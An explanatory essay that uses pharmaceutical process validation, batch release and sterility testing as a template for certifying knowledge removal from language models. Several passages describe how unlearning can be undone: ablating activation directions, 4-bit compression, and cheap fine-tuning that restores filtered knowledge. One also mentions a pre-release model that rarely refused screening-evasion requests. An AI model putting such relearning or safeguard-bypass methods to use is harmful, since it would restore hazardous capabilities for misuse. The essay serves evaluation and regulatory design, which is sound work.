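# Drug process validation and batch release as a template for certifying knowledge removal in language models

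## Certifying a drug batch and certifying that a model lacks knowledge

Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker has to show that the manufacturing process reliably gives good product and that the particular batch has passed its tests. Some developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models or remove it afterwards. This might be knowledge useful for making a biological weapon, for example. The field has no agreed way to show that these attempts have worked. Drug rules are a natural place to look for a template for the evidence a regulator would need, because regulators wrote them for products that nobody can inspect completely.

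### Knowledge in the weights

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a present-day model, these probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights slightly at each step to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough training, the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is", and in that sense it knows the capital.

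The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's knowledge as spread over very many weights and entangled with other knowledge, so an edit aimed at one fact can disturb unrelated ones. A developer can search the training text like a database and delete a document from it, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that no such operation exists for the finished weights.

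Developers want to remove some knowledge from their models mostly to prevent misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported work on biological weapons. A developer can block accounts only while it runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Training such a model to refuse dangerous questions helps little, because a short run of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of text) removes the refusals. Removing the knowledge itself leaves less for a user to extract once the refusals are gone.

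Developers have two ways to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. Unlearning takes a trained model and trains it further to make it worse at predicting a chosen body of text, the forget set, while ordinary training on other material protects the rest of its knowledge. In data filtering, the developer screens the training text and drops documents on the dangerous topic before training begins. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

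Filtering and unlearning aim at the same model. Let $D$ be the whole training text, $D_f$ the forget set and $A$ the training procedure. Filtering produces $A(D \setminus D_f)$, the model trained from scratch without the forget set. Unlearning starts from the existing model $A(D)$ and is meant to approximate $A(D \setminus D_f)$ at a small fraction of the cost. This matters because few developers could afford to retrain a large model each time someone finds another document that should have been excluded.

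This definition is about data, but a regulator would ask about knowledge. A developer can find and delete a single paper on designing viruses. A general grasp of how to synthesise a toxic molecule, an example from Bogen and colleagues, can rest on patterns across many documents, and it is far from clear which of those documents belong in the forget set. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied this choice with songs and books that a model should stop reproducing, presumably an easier case than virology. Forget sets assembled by searching for related text did not suppress the requested works selectively. A set chosen with the evaluation in mind nearly eliminated the requested passages, but it also suppressed a good deal that nobody had asked to remove.

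### Suppressed or removed

Residual knowledge is any target knowledge that stays in the weights after the procedure, whether or not it ever appears in the model's output. Removal is difficult to certify mostly because knowledge can remain without appearing there. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the data's influence on the weights, from suppression, which makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted content. They argue that most of what researchers now call unlearning in language models is suppression. Shankar and colleagues add a category between the two, in which the knowledge is weaker inside the model but partly recoverable.

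Shankar and colleagues describe an attack that shows the difference. Łucki and colleagues took models that had gone through unlearning and, without changing any weights, cancelled certain directions in the stream of numbers that passes between a model's layers. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. So the unlearning had left the knowledge in the models and only kept them from using it in their answers.

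The block can also fail without an attacker. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, a common step in which users round the weights coarsely to fit the model on smaller hardware.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation for why so much unlearning is shallow. The usual methods concentrate their edits on broad features that dangerous text shares with ordinary text, and a fine-tuning attacker naturally changes the same features. In one measurement, 34% of the attacker's change to the weights fell in that shared region, as did 33–41% of the change made by standard unlearning methods. The paper's own method, which steers its edits elsewhere, placed about 6% there and held up much better under attack. Suppressing knowledge without removing it may therefore be a flaw of current methods more than an unavoidable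 limit, but it means that a regulator cannot accept a claim of unlearning at face value.

### Three claims

A developer who signs a certificate of knowledge removal could be claiming any of these:

- Procedure: we followed a stated procedure for removing the knowledge.
- Test: the model fails stated tests of the knowledge. (Failing is the desired result here.)
- Absence: the knowledge is absent from the model, and nobody can cheaply restore it.

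Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, even though they sound like weaker and stronger versions of one assurance. Suppose a developer wants a model not to know the temperature at which a certain dangerous bacterium grows best, and the stated procedure is to drop every training document that contains the bacterium's name. The developer does exactly this and keeps the logs, so the procedure claim is true. But some older articles use a former name for the bacterium, and the filter misses them. The finished model gives the right temperature when asked, so the test claim is false.

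The developer now adds a round of unlearning. The model then gives wrong temperatures for all fifty phrasings of the question in the test, so the test claim is true. A sceptic briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on general microbiology text, asks the question again and gets the right answer. The text never states the temperature, so the answer must have come from the weights, and the absence claim is false.

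A model can lack knowledge that is cheap to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on protein sequences instead of human language, with viral proteins left out. The filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on everything else. Because the filtered models had never seen the viral sequences, one can fairly say that they lacked that specific knowledge. Fine-tuning them on the missing protein families nevertheless restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 in rented computing time for the largest model, which had three billion weights.

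How much this should worry a regulator depends on what else an attacker needs. Viral protein sequences are easy to obtain. For language models, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that good fine-tuning text may be the bottleneck. Even WMDP and its accompanying data, which are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter below 100 dollars, but they assume the attacker already has suitable text. Both points seem right, so a claim that a model lacks knowledge means little until the developer states how much computing and data an attacker could use without restoring it.

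*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. This treats a claim about how the model was trained as a claim that it lacks the knowledge.

### What regulators ask for now

As of December 2026, no regulator certifies that a language model lacks particular knowledge. The EU's AI Act comes closest in subject, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can do so, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document those risks. California is still working out how to implement its 2025 frontier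 AI law, the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 imposes safety, transparency and cybersecurity duties, including protecting model weights from theft, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. US federal review of models before release is voluntary, and OpenAI agreed to it in June 2026 (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

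Some language models undergo outside testing before release, which is a little like testing a drug batch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request. The tests measured the model's capabilities and whether its safeguards held. The testers found the model highly capable in biology, and nobody claimed that the knowledge was gone.

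Privacy regulators face the same problem because European law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how an authority might audit unlearning and fine those who do it inadequately, though no such scheme exists yet. The model starts from the premise that an inspector can check a deletion from a database with a query, whereas any check on unlearning gives only a probability. On the technical side, Shankar and colleagues write that the field "cannot currently certify" that any deployed unlearning has truly removed knowledge.

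### The drug maker's pairing

Makers of ordinary tablets face a version of this problem. Many tests destroy the tablet, so a factory can test only a sample and has to sell the rest untested. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules for making medicines consistently to their approved quality, therefore requires two kinds of evidence. Process validation means collecting evidence, from design through routine production, that the process consistently yields acceptable product. Release tests then check samples from each batch, a quantity made in one run and meant to be uniform, against a specification, the list of tests and limits that the product must meet. In the EU, a named expert must certify each batch before release. Validation provides evidence about the tablets that nobody tested, while release tests catch bad batches from a process that normally works.

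Process evidence is about how somebody made a product or a model. For a model, it would include the filter's code, the list of dropped documents and the training logs. Outcome evidence comes from testing the finished product or model, for example by checking a model's answers to hazard questions or its behaviour after an attempt to restore the knowledge. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, insist on this separation in a much simpler setting, where the knowledge must be removed only from a small final layer on top of a fixed model. Even with proof that the prescribed update ran, rounding errors may have pushed the released file outside its promised limits, so they check the file as well.

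The procedure claim rests on process evidence and the test claim on outcome evidence. The absence claim has no evidence of its own, so someone has to infer it from the other two kinds, much as a drug regulator infers the quality of untested tablets. That inference is sound for tablets because certain conditions hold, but one would expect it to fail in two places for models.

A chemist can measure a drug's active ingredient with an assay whose accuracy and detection limit are known. No test measures a model's hazard directly, and the substitutes are rough. WMDP's biology questions test knowledge of facts related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they built stricter versions of the test. Even so, they describe their attacks as giving only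 a lower bound on the worst a model might do.

The other difference is repetition. A tablet factory validates its process by running it many times, while a developer typically trains a flagship model once and changes the data, size and recipe for the next. Each model is in effect a batch of one, with no earlier identical batches to test in its place. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) illustrates how much results can vary between runs. The researchers filtered medical text out of the training data and also pushed the models away from such text at regular intervals during training. They then measured how much medical fine-tuning each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model with 113 million weights needed about three times as much as it would have with filtering alone. A model with a billion weights needed about twenty times as much, although the researchers had turned the suppression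 down at that size to protect general performance.

A developer who had validated the method on the small model would have greatly underestimated the large model's resistance, which is an error on the safe side. But resistance grew with each increase in size, and a trend like that might let developers use cheap small runs as evidence about an expensive large one. Unlike tablets, models can also be copied exactly, so a tester can ruin one copy without using up the product.

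## How an ordinary batch of tablets is validated, tested and certified

A company that makes a 50 mg tablet for high blood pressure might mix the active substance with fillers, wet the mixture to form granules, dry them, press them into tablets and seal the tablets in blister packs. One run might yield a million tablets. To sell them, the company needs a marketing authorisation, a licence in which a regulator approves the ingredients, the manufacturing process, the sites and the specification.

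Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), so a tablet can be chemically perfect and still be illegal to sell. The main American text on validation is *Process Validation* (2011), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies may use methods other than those it recommends, but the law requires them to validate the process.

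### Why testing the tablets is not enough

The FDA starts from the principle that a manufacturer must build quality into a drug, because quality "cannot be adequately assured merely by" inspection and testing. Part of the reason is that a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a mixing fault leaves 1,000 of the million tablets with far too little drug, and the laboratory tests 30 tablets picked at random. The chance that all 30 are good is $0.999^{30}$, or about 97%, so the laboratory would nearly always pass the batch. Testing 3,000 tablets would cut that chance to about 5%, but it would also destroy 3,000 tablets from every batch.

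Testing also covers only what somebody thought to include in the specification. In mid-2018 regulators learned that some sartans, a common family of blood-pressure drugs, contained nitrosamines, a class of chemicals that includes probable carcinogens and that nobody had expected to find there. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026), one cause was that makers of the active substance had not understood their own processes well enough during development. Inspectors also found that these companies had investigated quality problems inadequately. The affected tablets had reached patients through the ordinary release system, so the episode exposed weaknesses in both testing and validation as companies then practised it. European regulators plan to require makers of active substances to follow the EU's validation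 rules, which have so far been optional for them. A draft is due for consultation in December 2026 and the final text in April 2028.

### Designing the process

The FDA divides validation into three stages. In the first, process design, the company works out how it will make the tablet, mostly through laboratory and pilot-scale experiments. In process qualification, it then checks that the design works reproducibly in the real factory. Continued process verification goes on for as long as the company makes the product.

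During design, the company has to learn what makes its tablets vary. The FDA suggests experiments that change several inputs together, because inputs interact. For example, a drying time that works for small granules may leave large ones damp.

*Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026) uses the sealing of blister packs as an example. It is published by PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. An engineer keeps the machine at one speed and tries many combinations of sealing temperature and pressure. Each trial pack goes into a bath of dye under pressure and vacuum, and dye inside the pack reveals a leak. Packs leak if the sealing temperature or pressure is too low, and some also fail when both are high. The engineer chooses a setting in the middle of the safe region, then repeats the process at other speeds.

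By the end of this stage, the company has set operating limits for each step and written down why it chose them. If a step later runs outside its limits, those reasons help someone judge whether that did any harm.

### A protocol fixed in advance

In the second stage, the company first shows that its rooms, machines and supplies of water and air work as intended. It then makes full-size batches with its usual staff, equipment and materials, taking more samples than it will in routine production. A written protocol for these runs sets out the operating conditions, the data to collect, the tests and their acceptance limits, the sampling plan, the statistical methods and how to handle results that do not fit. The departments involved, including the quality unit, approve the protocol before the first run.

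Fixing all this beforehand keeps the company from choosing its criteria after seeing the results. The FDA adds that nobody should leave data out of the analysis without a documented scientific reason. Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), the validation annex to the EU's GMP guide, a company that changes an acceptance limit partway through has to record the change as a deviation and justify it, and it has to investigate any result outside the limits. PIC/S also wants the final report to list every validation batch that the company aborted or rejected; otherwise, a company could make ten batches and report the best three.

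The customary number of validation batches is three. The European Commission generally accepts that at least three consecutive batches, made under routine conditions, "could constitute a validation of the process", but each company must justify its own number and may need to add data from later batches. The FDA gives no number. PIC/S, whose new recommendations took effect on 1 October 2026, calls the three-batch wording transitory and expects the next version of Annex 15 to base the number on risk, with more batches for a more variable process. Three successful batches are weak statistical evidence by themselves, so the custom relies heavily on what the company learned during design.

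The FDA allows a company to sell a batch before it has finished qualifying the process, but expects this to happen rarely, for example when a drug has very few patients or is in short supply. The batch must still pass its release tests, and the company has to follow complaints closely and reassess what it has already sold if later runs go badly. A developer who trains one flagship model and publishes the weights is in this position every time, and cannot recall the model.

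The third stage begins with routine sales. The company keeps sampling at the heightened level until it has enough data to estimate how much the process normally varies, then samples less. The FDA recommends that someone trained in statistics design this monitoring, so that staff neither overreact to one odd result nor miss a slow drift. Patient complaints and machine operators' reports also count as data.

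### One batch in the laboratory

Suppose the process is now in routine use and batch 417 comes off the line. US regulations require representative samples and a sampling plan that gives statistical confidence, so a technician takes tablets from across the run instead of only from the last drum.

For the main assay, a chemist dissolves some of the tablets, separates the ingredients in a chromatograph and compares the signal from the active substance with that from a reference sample of known purity. If the specification allows 95–105% of the stated 50 mg and the result is 99.2%, the batch passes this test. The laboratory can rely on the result because it has already tried the method on samples of known content and knows how far a reading can be from the true value. Other tests check that the tablets contain the right substance, dissolve fast enough and all have about the same dose, and that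 known impurities stay below their limits.

Suppose the assay gives 93.8%. The laboratory first looks for a mistake of its own, such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument, and a documented mistake can justify setting the result aside. It is not allowed to keep repeating the test until it gets a better number. If it finds no mistake, the investigation moves to the factory, where an operator might have weighed out too little active substance or the mixer might have stopped early. Nobody may certify the batch until the investigation has gone far enough to support a decision. If the low result stands, the batch has failed its specification.

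### What the Qualified Person checks

In the EU, a batch that passes its laboratory tests still cannot be released until the named expert, called the Qualified Person (QP), certifies it. Before certification, the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site, and physical or electronic barriers keep it out of saleable stock. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) sets out the QP's tasks. These seem unlikely to change soon, since EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) includes no revision of this annex through 2028.

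Only three duties are strictly personal to the QP, who must make sure that the factory's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that the certification is recorded in a register. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years.

The QP is also responsible for 21 further points but may delegate the work on all of them, to trained colleagues or to outside firms. They fall roughly into six kinds:

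- Supply chain (eleven points): who made and handled the ingredients and the tablets, whether auditors have visited the sites, whether materials came from approved sources, and whether contracts, shipping and the pack's anti-counterfeiting features are in order.
- Validated state (four points): whether production and testing follow GMP and match the marketing authorisation, whether the processes are still validated and the staff trained, and whether the company keeps inspecting itself.
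- Records (one point): whether they are complete, have the right signatures and show every required check made during production.
- Test data (two points): whether the finished tablets meet the specification, and whether continuing tests of the product's shelf life still support release. For some products the regulator lets measurements made during production replace the final test.
- Deviations (two points): whether investigations have gone far enough, and whether any open complaint or recall counts against the batch.
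- Changes (one point): whether somebody has assessed the effect of any change to production or testing.

Only one of the 21 points directly concerns whether the finished batch passed its tests. About half concern where things came from and who handled them, though a few points could be grouped differently.

No single person could check all this first-hand when a product's ingredients may come from several continents. The European Commission lets QPs rely on the company's quality system, provided they have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. If an outside firm audits a supplier, the QP must have access to the documents and confirm that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing. Where several EU factories share the work, a QP at each one signs for its part, and the QP who certifies the finished batch can rely on those signatures. Overall responsibility stays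 with that last QP, according to EMA's Q&A document, *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*.

The certificate is a short document giving the product, the batch number, the destination country and the QP's name and signature, with one sentence certifying that every stage of manufacture complied with GMP and the marketing authorisation. It does not certify that the tablet is safe, because the regulator already decided that, largely from clinical trials. The QP attests that batch 417 is the product the regulator approved. This is something like making the procedure claim and the test claim together, and it is enough because somebody else has already established how the specification relates to what happens in patients. Nobody has established how a set of hazard questions relates to what an attacker could do with a model.

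### When a step goes wrong but the tablets pass

Suppose a faulty sensor let the dryer run six degrees above its limit for ten minutes while batch 417 was inside, but every test on the finished tablets came out normal. The company has still departed from its authorised process, so under a strict reading of the certificate, the QP could not sign.

Under Section 3 of Annex 16, the QP may consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation in production or testing if the batch meets the specifications registered in its marketing authorisation. The company must investigate thoroughly, correct the root cause and conclude, through a documented risk assessment, that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. It must also consider adding the batch to its shelf-life testing programme, in case the heat caused slow damage that does not show yet.

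EMA interprets this rule fairly narrowly. A company may sometimes accept material partway through production that misses its registered specification, if a risk assessment confirms that the miss did no harm, but the rule does not cover a finished batch that fails its specification. It also never covers planned deviations, and a deviation counts as "unexpected" only until somebody discovers it. If the dryer had overheated three batches before anyone noticed, the QP could consider all three. A company that kept using the faulty dryer afterwards would be changing its process, and would have to apply for a change to its authorisation. The authorities may make an exception when a shortage threatens, and let certification continue while the company makes repairs.

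The rule allows leeway in the process but requires strict adherence to the specification, which seems reasonable for a tablet. The company knows from design-stage experiments how heat affects the active substance, and the assay would very probably detect any serious loss.

### The same checks for an unlearned model

Most items on the QP's list have an obvious counterpart in an unlearning pipeline, which is the sequence of steps that turns an existing model and a forget set into the weights the developer ships.

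| Check on a tablet batch | Counterpart for an unlearned model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Origin and exact version of the starting model, the forget set and the other training text | Almost unchanged, if the developer has the records |
| Qualification protocol | Code, hyperparameters and pass criteria, fixed before the run | Almost unchanged |
| Validated state | Repeated successful runs of the same procedure | In part: each new model needs new runs |
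| Batch records | Training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model | Almost unchanged, and often more complete |
| Batch number | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Better than the original |
| Changes | Version history of the code and data | Almost unchanged |
| Deviation reports | Reports of crashes, skipped data and altered settings | The reporting carries over, the judgement of harm does not |
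| Test data | Hazard questions and relearning tests | Poorly |

The supply chain is easier to document for files than for powders. A developer can compute a hash of the forget set, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the text. An auditor can then recompute the hash to check that the file is the same one. But a company that downloads an open-weight model and applies unlearning to it may not know what text the model was originally trained on. It is then in a similar position to a tablet maker who buys an active substance from a factory that no auditor has visited, and whose tablets the QP could not certify.

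Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before a training run, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be and how many adjustments to make. They correspond to the dryer temperature and the pressing force. A developer could technically fix them in a signed protocol, together with the test results that will count as success. Adopting the PIC/S rule about listing aborted and rejected batches would be more demanding. Developers often try many settings and keep the model that scores best. If one of sixty settings passed, a regulator should know about the other fifty-nine, because the pass may be due more to luck, or to tuning against the test, than to a sound method.

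A developer could imitate the three consecutive batches by running the unlearning step three times, starting each time from the same trained model and changing only the random order of the text, then testing all three results. This is feasible because unlearning takes much less compute than training. It would show whether the step works reliably on that model. It would not validate the step for next year's model, which will differ in size and training data, so the model as a whole would still be a batch of one.

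Logs suit regulators well because software can record every step of a run as it happens, while factories still depend in places on operators filling in forms. An outside expert could also rerun the unlearning from the saved starting point and check whether it produces nearly the same model. A log can be false, as a batch record can, but a rerun would expose many falsehoods that no inspector could find in a completed paper form.

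The shipped weights are easier to identify than a tablet, because a hash is computed from the file itself, while a batch number is only a label on a pack. But the certificate then covers only that file. The 4-bit rounding that defeats existing unlearning methods produces a different file with a different hash. EU drug rules cover a similar but milder case. A firm that repackages an already released batch for another country needs the authority's approval, and its own QP must certify the repackaged product. A regulator could require the same of a company that sells a compressed model, but could hardly require it of everyone who downloads open weights.

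The resemblance becomes misleading when there are deviations. Suppose an unlearning run crashes and, after the restart, skips 2,000 of the 40,000 documents in the forget set. The finished model still fails every hazard question, as the developer wants. Under a rule copied from Annex 16, the developer could ship it after judging the impact negligible. But that judgment would lack two supports that were present in the dryer case. The developer has no earlier experiments showing what those 2,000 documents contributed, and the hazard questions might not cover their subject. Even if they do, the run may only have suppressed the knowledge, and the questions are poor at distinguishing suppression from removal.

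The rule for models, then, should probably be stricter about process than the one for tablets. The European Commission is already somewhat stricter about biological medicines, for which companies must consider that any departure from the approved process can affect safety in unexpected ways. After the crash, it makes sense to go back to the starting model and run the step again with all the documents, which takes little compute. A developer who relies on filtering has a harder choice, because if the filter let 2,000 documents through and nobody noticed until training had finished, fixing the mistake means training the whole model again.

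### An assay and a million tablets

The comparison fails most seriously at test data, because hazard questions don't measure a model's knowledge directly the way a chemist's assay measures the substance of concern. Asking more questions reduces the chance of missing a topic but doesn't help detect knowledge that has been suppressed rather than removed.

Language models also lack the other support, a batch of a million similar units. Copies of a model are identical, so testers do not need to sample them the way they pick 30 tablets from a batch. They still have to sample inputs, because nobody can try every question, phrasing and attack. Sampling works for tablets partly because patients do not choose which tablet they get, so if one in a thousand is faulty, about one dose in a thousand goes wrong. But if one phrasing in a thousand draws out the dangerous answer, an attacker can keep trying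 until they find it, and it may then work on every copy in the world. A regulator can therefore learn very little about a model from a defect rate that would be tolerable in some products.

For some drugs, the final test cannot detect what matters most. The FDA calls for special attention to operating limits and to monitoring during production in two situations. The first is when a property is hard to measure because of the limits of sampling or detection, as with microbial contamination and viral clearance. The second is when nobody can characterise a product well enough to say which properties define its quality. A language model is more like both of these cases than it is like an ordinary tablet.

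## Sterile injections, where the final test is too weak to rely on

The FDA lists microbial contamination among the properties that are hard to measure, and it matters most in injections, which bypass the body's outer defences. Hansard (1972), the record of British parliamentary debates, covers the inquiry into five deaths at Devonport Hospital, where patients had received contaminated dextrose infusions. The manufacturer had sent out 666 bottles from the faulty part of the batch. Investigators traced 155 of them and found that about a third of those were contaminated. A few surviving bacteria can be enough to cause harm, because they multiply in storage. *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution* (1973), *The Lancet*'s account of the incident, reports that bacteria from the bottles reached about ten million per millilitre after three weeks in dextrose at room temperature.

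### What twenty vials can show

In a sterility test, a technician opens some vials from the batch, adds the contents to a nutrient broth, keeps the broth warm for a week or more and looks for growth. Like many tablet tests, this destroys the samples.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the vials is contaminated and the laboratory picks 20 at random. If the broth reveals every contaminated vial, the batch passes with probability $(1-p)^{20}$.

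| Contaminated vials | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 20 | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.03% |

Testing somewhat more vials hardly helps. If one vial in a thousand is contaminated, a test of 40 vials still misses the problem 96% of the time, according to *USP Sterility Test*, an article by Prince from a testing laboratory. The test catches only gross failures. *New England Compounding Center Receives FDA 483* (Friedman, 2012) cites an FDA inspection that found live microbes in all 50 vials tested from one lot of a steroid injection, so any sample from those vials would have failed. The company also had no evidence that its steam cycle worked.

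The table overstates how well the test works, because real broths do not reveal every contaminated vial. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), the part of the EU's GMP guide on releasing batches from process data, notes that a broth may support the growth of some microbes and not others. Sampling can also miss contaminated vials. If a steriliser has a cold corner and the technician takes all 20 vials from the warm side, the batch will pass however many vials in the corner are contaminated.

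A pass is also weak evidence that the steriliser worked. Selkon, Sisson and Ingham (1979) point out in *The use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids* that the vials may have contained no bacteria before sterilisation, or only kinds that die easily. The next batch might start with tougher ones. According to the European Pharmacopoeia, quoted in BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022), a satisfactory result means only that the laboratory found no microbe in the sample under the test conditions.

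### Eight minutes of steam

Drug makers therefore get most of their assurance from the process. Where the product can stand it, they seal the vials and then heat them with steam, typically at 121 °C. At a constant temperature, each extra minute kills roughly the same proportion of whatever microbes are left, so engineers count in powers of ten. A log reduction is the power of ten by which a step cuts a contaminant: going from 100 organisms to 10 is 1 log, and 4 log means ten-thousandfold. The time needed for 1 log at a stated temperature is the D value. If a vial starts with $N_0$ organisms, the expected number after $t$ minutes is

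$$N = N_0 \times 10^{-t/D}.$$

If a vial starts with 100 organisms and the D value is one minute, the expected number of survivors per vial is one after two minutes. After three minutes it is 0.1, so about one vial in ten still has a survivor. After the full eight-minute cycle it is $100 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-6}$, or one survivor per million vials.

That last figure is the sterility assurance level, which *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*, quoting the international standard, defines as the probability of a single live microorganism on an item after sterilisation. The US Pharmacopeia's chapter *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* explains that no one can establish that a whole batch is completely free of live microbes, so it defines a sterile batch as one where the chance of a contaminated unit is acceptably remote. For injections sterilised after sealing, the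 accepted chance is one in a million or lower.

Nobody could confirm this by testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one vial in a million was contaminated, a laboratory would have to test about three million vials and find no growth in any of them. The company calculates the figure instead, so the figure will be wrong if the inputs are wrong. If the microbes were more resistant than expected and the true D value was two minutes, the same eight-minute cycle would reduce them by only 4 log and leave one vial in a hundred contaminated. The 20-vial test would then pass the batch 82% of the time.

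Companies check the inputs with biological indicators, which are packages of bacterial spores chosen for their resistance to heat. In the Pharmacopeia's example, the spores have a D value of 1.5 minutes and the cycle lasts 12 minutes, which again gives 8 log. A product that starts with 100 such organisms would end with about a one-in-a-million chance that any survive. If an indicator starts with a million spores, about one indicator in a hundred should still show growth. A laboratory can observe a rate of one in a hundred but not one in a million. Because both figures depend on the same rate of killing, observing the first supports the second. The spores are normally tougher than the microbes in the product, so any error should be on the safe side. For products that tolerate a lot of heat, companies often use an "overkill" cycle of about 12 log, enough to bring even a million resistant spores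 down to one in a million.

The same reasoning underlies the FDA's rule on operating limits and monitoring for properties that are hard to measure. The company has to write those controls into its production records. The rule also covers viruses, whose removal companies study by adding a known virus.

Selkon and colleagues showed that spore tests and product sterility tests can give very different results. Over 14 months, their hospital laboratory in Newcastle monitored 1,027 steam cycles, each meant to hold bottles of fluid at 115 °C for 30 minutes. They selected spores that mostly survived 20 minutes at that temperature but died within 25, and put them in two bottles at the coldest points of each load. Growth therefore meant that the cycle had fallen short. Spores grew after 56 cycles, but sterility tests on the products from those cycles found a microbe in only one.

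The other 55 products were not necessarily contaminated. As the researchers acknowledge, a weak cycle may still have killed the few ordinary microbes present. But the sterility test had given almost no warning that the sterilisers were failing.

The temperature records were misleading as well. In the largest episode, which affected 37 cycles, both the ordinary charts and a more accurate six-channel recorder showed the full 30 minutes at 115 °C. The recorder was reading 2 °C too high, and the sterilisers had reached only 113 °C. In another episode, an operator had used the heating time for 600 ml bottles on a load of one-litre bottles. The chart was accurate, but nobody had compared it with the load. The laboratory found these faults only because it had an independent check on the records, so process evidence needs testing too.

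### Releasing a batch on its records

Since the sterility test adds so little, regulators allow some companies to skip it for the finished product and release a sterilised batch on its process records. This is called parametric release. Annex 17 allows it only for products sterilised in their final container by steam, dry heat or ionising radiation. As long as the seal holds, nothing can get in after sterilisation. Many biological medicines would not survive such treatment, so their makers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and fill the vials in a very clean room. These products do not qualify for parametric release. No later step can remove a microbe that gets in during filling.

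A company that wants parametric release needs a history of good compliance and a documented programme covering everything from the design of the building to repairs. Several of the conditions concern individual batches:

- The company counts the microbes in each batch before sterilisation, taking samples where it expects the worst contamination. It identifies any organisms it finds, in case they form heat-resistant spores.
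- It calibrates its measuring instruments against national or international standards.
- Two independent checkers compare the sterilisation record with the specification. They can be two people, or one person and a validated computer system.
- Before release, somebody assesses and approves any changes, deviations and maintenance work.

PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release* (2001) also asks for large safety margins and for revalidation at least once a year. The officials who assess the product and those who inspect the factory must agree before the company may drop the test, and either group can start withdrawing the approval if it loses confidence.

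Annex 17 also rules out using a passing sterility test to release a batch whose sterilisation record is outside its limits. If a record shows a dip in temperature, and the company thinks it equally likely that the cycle was adequate or that it left 1% of vials contaminated, a pass on 20 vials lowers the chance of contamination only from 50% to 45%. In the case of the overheated dryer, by contrast, good results on the finished tablets were useful evidence because the assay could detect most of the possible damage. A failed sterility test still counts fully against the batch. The US Pharmacopeia's chapter *Sterility Tests* treats growth as conclusive evidence that the product has failed the test, even if another method gives a different answer.

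The test may still be worth keeping. PIC/S mentions the view that it provides the last chance to catch a failure, and technicians handling the vials have sometimes noticed faults that no other check had found, such as problems with the seal. If the test has been useful in this way, PIC/S wants the company to introduce a replacement check before dropping the test.

Parametric release is one form of real time release testing, in which measurements during production replace some or all of the tests on the finished product. When a company controls a property indirectly in this way, it writes "Complies if tested" on the batch's certificate of analysis, with a footnote explaining why. A certificate of knowledge removal could use the same convention to show which entries the developer measured and which it inferred.

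### A question bank as a sterility test

Testing a model with hazard questions has two of the sterility test's weaknesses. The questions cover only a small part of what a user could ask, and each question format brings out only some kinds of knowledge. Suppressed knowledge is something like a microbe that would grow in a patient but not in the laboratory's broth. The third weakness does not apply, because asking a question does not use up the model.

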